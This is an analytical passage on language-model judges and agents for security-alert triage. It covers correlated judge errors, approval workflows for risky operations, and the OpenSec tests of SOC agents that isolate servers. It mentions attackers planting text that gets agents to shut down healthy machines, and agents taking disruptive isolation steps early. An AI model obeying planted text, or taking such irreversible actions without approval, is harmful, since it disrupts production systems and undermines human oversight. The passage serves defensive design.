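*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) also found that structured searching helps. The workflow starts with a summary of the network logs. A model then chooses from prepared searches, summarises the evidence and gives a verdict. Four small or older models were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it. The test data covered only two half-hour periods on one web server, and only one period included an attack, so repeated runs measure the models' consistency rather than their performance on varied alerts.

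If AIDA's error rates held for the 0.4% judge's 409 daily alarms, about 13 alarms would reach people, and 8.7 of them would be real attacks. With the simplest method, about 6 would reach people, and 5.4 would be real. Even the simplest method would help a team that now finds 2.2 attacks, but a team that can already check all 409 alarms would find 5.4 attacks with it instead of 9. At about 11 cents an alert, AIDA would investigate the alarms for $45 a day, so its main drawback is the attacks it would close by mistake.

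*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners and found that their concern shifted from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegated more work to language models.

### When two judges make the same mistakes

The calculation for AIDA assumes that the investigator's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. Suppose judge A raises the usual 409 alarms and judge B reviews them. If B also flags an operation,

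odds after both flags = odds after A's flag × P(B flags | hostile, A flagged) / P(B flags | harmless, A flagged)

Suppose B confirms 90% of the real alarms. If B's errors are independent of A's, it also flags 0.4% of the harmless operations that A flagged, but if B tends to make the same mistakes as A, it might flag 80% of them.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms left, of 400 | 1.6 | 320 |
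| Real alarms left, of 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Precision | 84% | 2.5% |

A flag from judge B multiplies the odds of an attack by 225 if the two judges' errors are independent, but only by 1.1 if they share errors. With shared errors, precision barely rises from 2.2%, so a team that can check 100 flags a day would find 2.5 attacks instead of 2.2 while also paying for a second judge.

How much judges' errors overlap depends on why they are wrong. In the comparison of five methods, all five missed the same 26 attacks, compared with about 9 if their misses had been independent. Escalating every alert that at least one method flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks (88%), far more than any one method alone, but would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts (14%). No harmless alert was flagged by all five methods, and most false alarms in AuditBench likewise came from only one or two of the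 five models. Another model can therefore often clear an alarm that one model raised because of an odd file name.

A second review can reduce false alarms even when it uses the same model as the first. Auto mode's second pass clears about 95% of the alarms its first pass raises on harmless calls. But further review cannot supply a missing fact. Three of the 225 attack alerts had a log entry identical to a harmless one apart from the time and process number, and AIDA missed all three. If judge A flags a role grant because it cannot see the ticket, giving judge B access to the ticket system would help more than giving it a different model. The paper on AIDA suggests adding change records and approved maintenance work to AIDA's searches, but does not test this.

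### Matching the remedy to the operation

The right remedy depends on how often people perform an operation and how easily they can undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Restarting a test service | Deleting expired backups |
| Rare | Widening an access role | Sending customer data to an outside auditor |

Blocking common operations that are easy to undo often does more harm than the mistakes it prevents. A company can let these operations run, keep a log and a way to restore the earlier state, and rank any alarms for later review. An investigating agent also suits them, because wrongly closing an alarm does limited damage.

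Common operations that are hard to undo need a decision before they run, but there are too many for people to decide them all. At two minutes each, 5,000 confirmations a day would take 167 hours. With a typed request, a rule can check that a backup is in the right folder and past its expiry date, and send only exceptions to a person. The company has to keep the rule consistent with its systems, or it will get false alarms like those from Jing's mismatched folders. It could also hold deleted backups for a week before erasing them, which makes deletion easy to undo but uses more storage.

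A rare operation that is easy to undo, such as most role grants, justifies looking up a ticket and setting an expiry date. A monitor with access to the same records can review the grant afterwards. But removing a role does not undo any copying of data by its holder, so granting a role that gives access to billing records counts as hard to undo.

For those, a second person should approve the exact command, once, through a channel the requester does not control. Twenty such approvals a day would take 40 minutes. The judge's false alarms matter little here because a person checks every case. The approver may approve by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and so needs a ticket or a contract to compare with the request.

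Some SOC agents can respond to an alarm by cutting a server off from the network, which is itself a privileged operation and may disrupt a working production server as much as an attack would. *OpenSec* (2026) tests such agents with misleading evidence and distinguishes willingness to act from acting correctly. In its example, GPT-5.2 isolated systems at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 70% of the exercise investigating first. Acting early can stop an intruder from spreading, but attackers who know that an agent acts quickly can plant text that gets it to shut down healthy machines. Isolating a production server should therefore require the same kind of approval as deleting its data, unless the company has decided in advance that a needless outage is less harmful than letting an intruder spread.
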